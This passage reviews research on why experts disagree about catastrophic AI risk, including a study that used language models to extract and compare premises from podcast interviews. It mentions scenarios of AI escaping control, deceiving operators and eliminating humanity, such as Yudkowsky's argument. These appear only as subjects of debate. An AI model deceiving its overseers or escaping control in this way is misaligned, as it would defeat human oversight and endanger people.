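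The most revealing answers may be those to an open question on the top misconception about catastrophic AI risk. One respondent said it was the belief that the risk comes from rogue AI and not from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate", a view very close to Kasirzadeh's hypothesis. Another was more worried about unethical corporations. A third named the idea that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in films, and a fourth objected to the assumption that all the warnings are about today's language models. Asked whether catastrophic risks are overstated, each of them could easily have had a different risk in mind.

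### Extracting premises from a podcast

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compares people's reasoning without asking them to take part in a study. It uses long interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. The sample covers the first 493 episodes, from 2018 to March 2026, except for two that were unavailable.

Language models did most of the work. They first summarized what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI. Two models then independently listed the guest's conclusions and premises and how they fit together, and a third compared the two lists and wrote the final version. The models sorted premises into five kinds:

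- **Factual:** no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely.
- **Forecast:** superintelligence will emerge gradually.
- **Causal:** making AI systems better makes them easier to control.
- **Evaluative:** replacing human company with AI is undesirable.
- **Definitional:** true connection requires being deeply seen and understood.

On existential risk, the models identified 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, excluding pairs from the same person, which left 9,182 pairs. The models then classified each pair by whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions. They classified 82% of the pairs as inconsistent, compared with 37% for AI's effect on jobs and 26% for its effect on human relationships. By this measure, optimists and pessimists contradict each other more often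 about existential risk than about jobs or relationships, although the models classified more than 1,600 of the existential risk pairs as compatible.

The models searched each conflicting pair for premises that couldn't both be true. They counted a disagreement as a "root" if it would remain after the others were settled. The table compares the roots with what we would expect if people disagreed about each kind of premise in proportion to how often they used it.

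| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitional | 4.0% | 5.5% |

Guests disagreed mostly about how AI would behave and what would happen, and less often than expected about present facts or which outcomes would be good. The difference for definitions is small enough that it could be due to chance. Koçak and colleagues note that the adversarial collaboration also traced the dispute to forecasts and causes more than to morals. That collaboration also appeared in a journal as Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

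But the five kinds of premise don't include a separate one for what counts as good evidence, which the forecasters disagreed about. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge this. In a few unclear cases, they used the evaluative category, which also covers disputes about what is desirable, for disputes over whether evidence or probability estimates justify a belief.

### LeCun and Yampolskiy

Their main example is the disagreement between two computer scientists, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. Field reports that Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99% and that LeCun puts it at effectively zero.

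According to the models, LeCun concluded that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, any more than they can build a perpetual motion machine. The models found seven conflicts between their premises, three of them roots:

- whether AI will develop gradually enough for safety measures to keep up
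- whether well-behaved AI systems can be used against rogue ones, or whether one failure would be final
- whether the historical pattern of people finding countermeasures applies to a danger that gives no second chance

All three questions are good and researchable, but the premises behind them conflict less than the list suggests. For the first question, the models set LeCun's forecast that superintelligence will emerge gradually against Yampolskiy's forecast that AI systems will keep improving, eventually modify themselves, and interact with malicious people. These forecasts could both come true. The four conflicts that aren't roots all depend on this first one.

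Even the two conclusions may be compatible. LeCun compares AI to jet engines, which engineers made very reliable over decades without being able to guarantee that none would ever fail. Suppose a superintelligence has a 0.1% chance of escaping human control each year. The risk is about 1% over ten years, which LeCun might call manageable, but 63% over 1,000 years, so Yampolskiy would be right that control isn't permanent. They really disagree about how likely a failure is and how soon it would come, and neither set of extracted premises includes a number for either.

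The comparison also leaves out much of what LeCun said. All eight of Yampolskiy's premises appear in at least one conflict, but only seven of LeCun's 15 do. The other eight include his claim that "doomers" assume superintelligence will arrive as a single event in which one machine suddenly takes over. Yampolskiy's extracted argument makes no such assumption, so the objection doesn't apply to it. The objection is stronger against Bostrom, whose argument requires one project to get far ahead. Several of the other unmatched premises are about biological weapons and machine persuasion, which Yampolskiy's argument doesn't mention.

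The models count a disagreement only when two people make incompatible claims about the same proposition, so they don't count a critic's attack on a premise the other person doesn't hold. A low count could therefore mean that two people mostly agree or that they are discussing different things.

### When the models misjudge a conflict

The models can also make the opposite mistake and count an objection that misses its target as a disagreement. The investor Marc Andreessen made a version of the literal-genie objection when he complained that arguments for existential risk describe an AI clever enough to destroy the world but so limited that bugs or blind rule-following would derail it. The models paired this with an argument by Yudkowsky in which an AI finds security flaws, deceives its operators and escapes. They recorded a root disagreement about causes, although Yudkowsky's argument doesn't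 require the AI to misunderstand its instructions.

Another difficulty is that for 76% of conclusions, the models supplied at least one premise the guest hadn't stated, on the assumption that the guest was reasoning coherently. This charitable reading risks attributing to people something they never endorsed. Some additions are safe. For example, the models supplied for Yampolskiy the premise that no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely, which he would surely accept.

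Other added premises matter more. The models added a premise to Andreessen's argument, that claims about AI destroying humanity are extraordinary, and then counted it as one of his disagreements with Yudkowsky. He probably does believe it, but readers can't tell from the count that he didn't say it in the material analysed. About a third of all causal premises were unstated, and causal premises were the largest source of root disagreements.

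Two doctoral students checked 200 extracted arguments against the summaries and accepted 196 without reservation. This is good evidence that the models extracted premises from the summaries accurately, but nobody asked the guests whether they recognized the arguments as their own. Koçak and colleagues describe no similar human check of the later step, in which the models decided which premises conflict. They report how often the models agreed at that step, but the models could have made the same mistakes.

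### How many arguments there are on each side

Koçak and colleagues also grouped the arguments by causal story and identified 38 optimistic stories about existential risk and 32 pessimistic ones. The most common pessimistic story, in which a misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity, accounts for only 14 arguments. In seven others, governments or companies use AI to gain lasting control over everyone else, and in three, AI helps malicious people cause a catastrophe.

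In the second most common optimistic story, the danger comes from people misusing AI, not from AI acting on its own. Someone who believes this shares many views with pessimists who fear dictators. But because one is labelled an optimist and the other a pessimist, the method involves looking for a conflict between them. An optimist who denies that machines will have their own goals might have a good objection to the misaligned superintelligence scenario but none to the dictator scenario.

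### Misunderstanding and disagreement

The three studies give different impressions of how far the two sides talk past each other, partly because they looked at different people. In the adversarial collaboration, participants had weeks to correct misunderstandings and still disagreed almost as much at the end. Most of Field's respondents barely knew a term central to several versions of the argument. Most of the podcast guests were talking to Lex Fridman, so they were often answering someone other than the person the researchers paired them with.

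Together, the studies suggest that the two sides do misunderstand each other, but that most of their disagreement would remain even if they didn't. The evidence that it would remain is stronger, because the adversarial collaboration came close to testing this directly. However, it involved only 22 people, whom the researchers had chosen for their strong disagreement, and people with less extreme views might converge more. The evidence of misunderstanding consists of a vocabulary test, some written comments and a few worked examples, so nobody knows how often critics attack a premise their opponents don't hold.

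Koçak and colleagues hope that disputes about forecasts and causes will shrink as evidence accumulates, because these disputes can be at least partly tested. The adversarial collaboration suggests this may take a long time. Its participants spent two months looking for a question whose answer would bring their views together by 2030, and the best one they found would close about a twentieth of the gap.

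A more direct study would show published objections to people who defend different versions of the argument and ask them whether each objection contradicts a claim they rely on. Independent readers would have to check the answers against the texts, since authors have an interest in saying that critics missed their argument. The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was an unplanned trial of this method, and it corrected several misreadings without settling the main objections.
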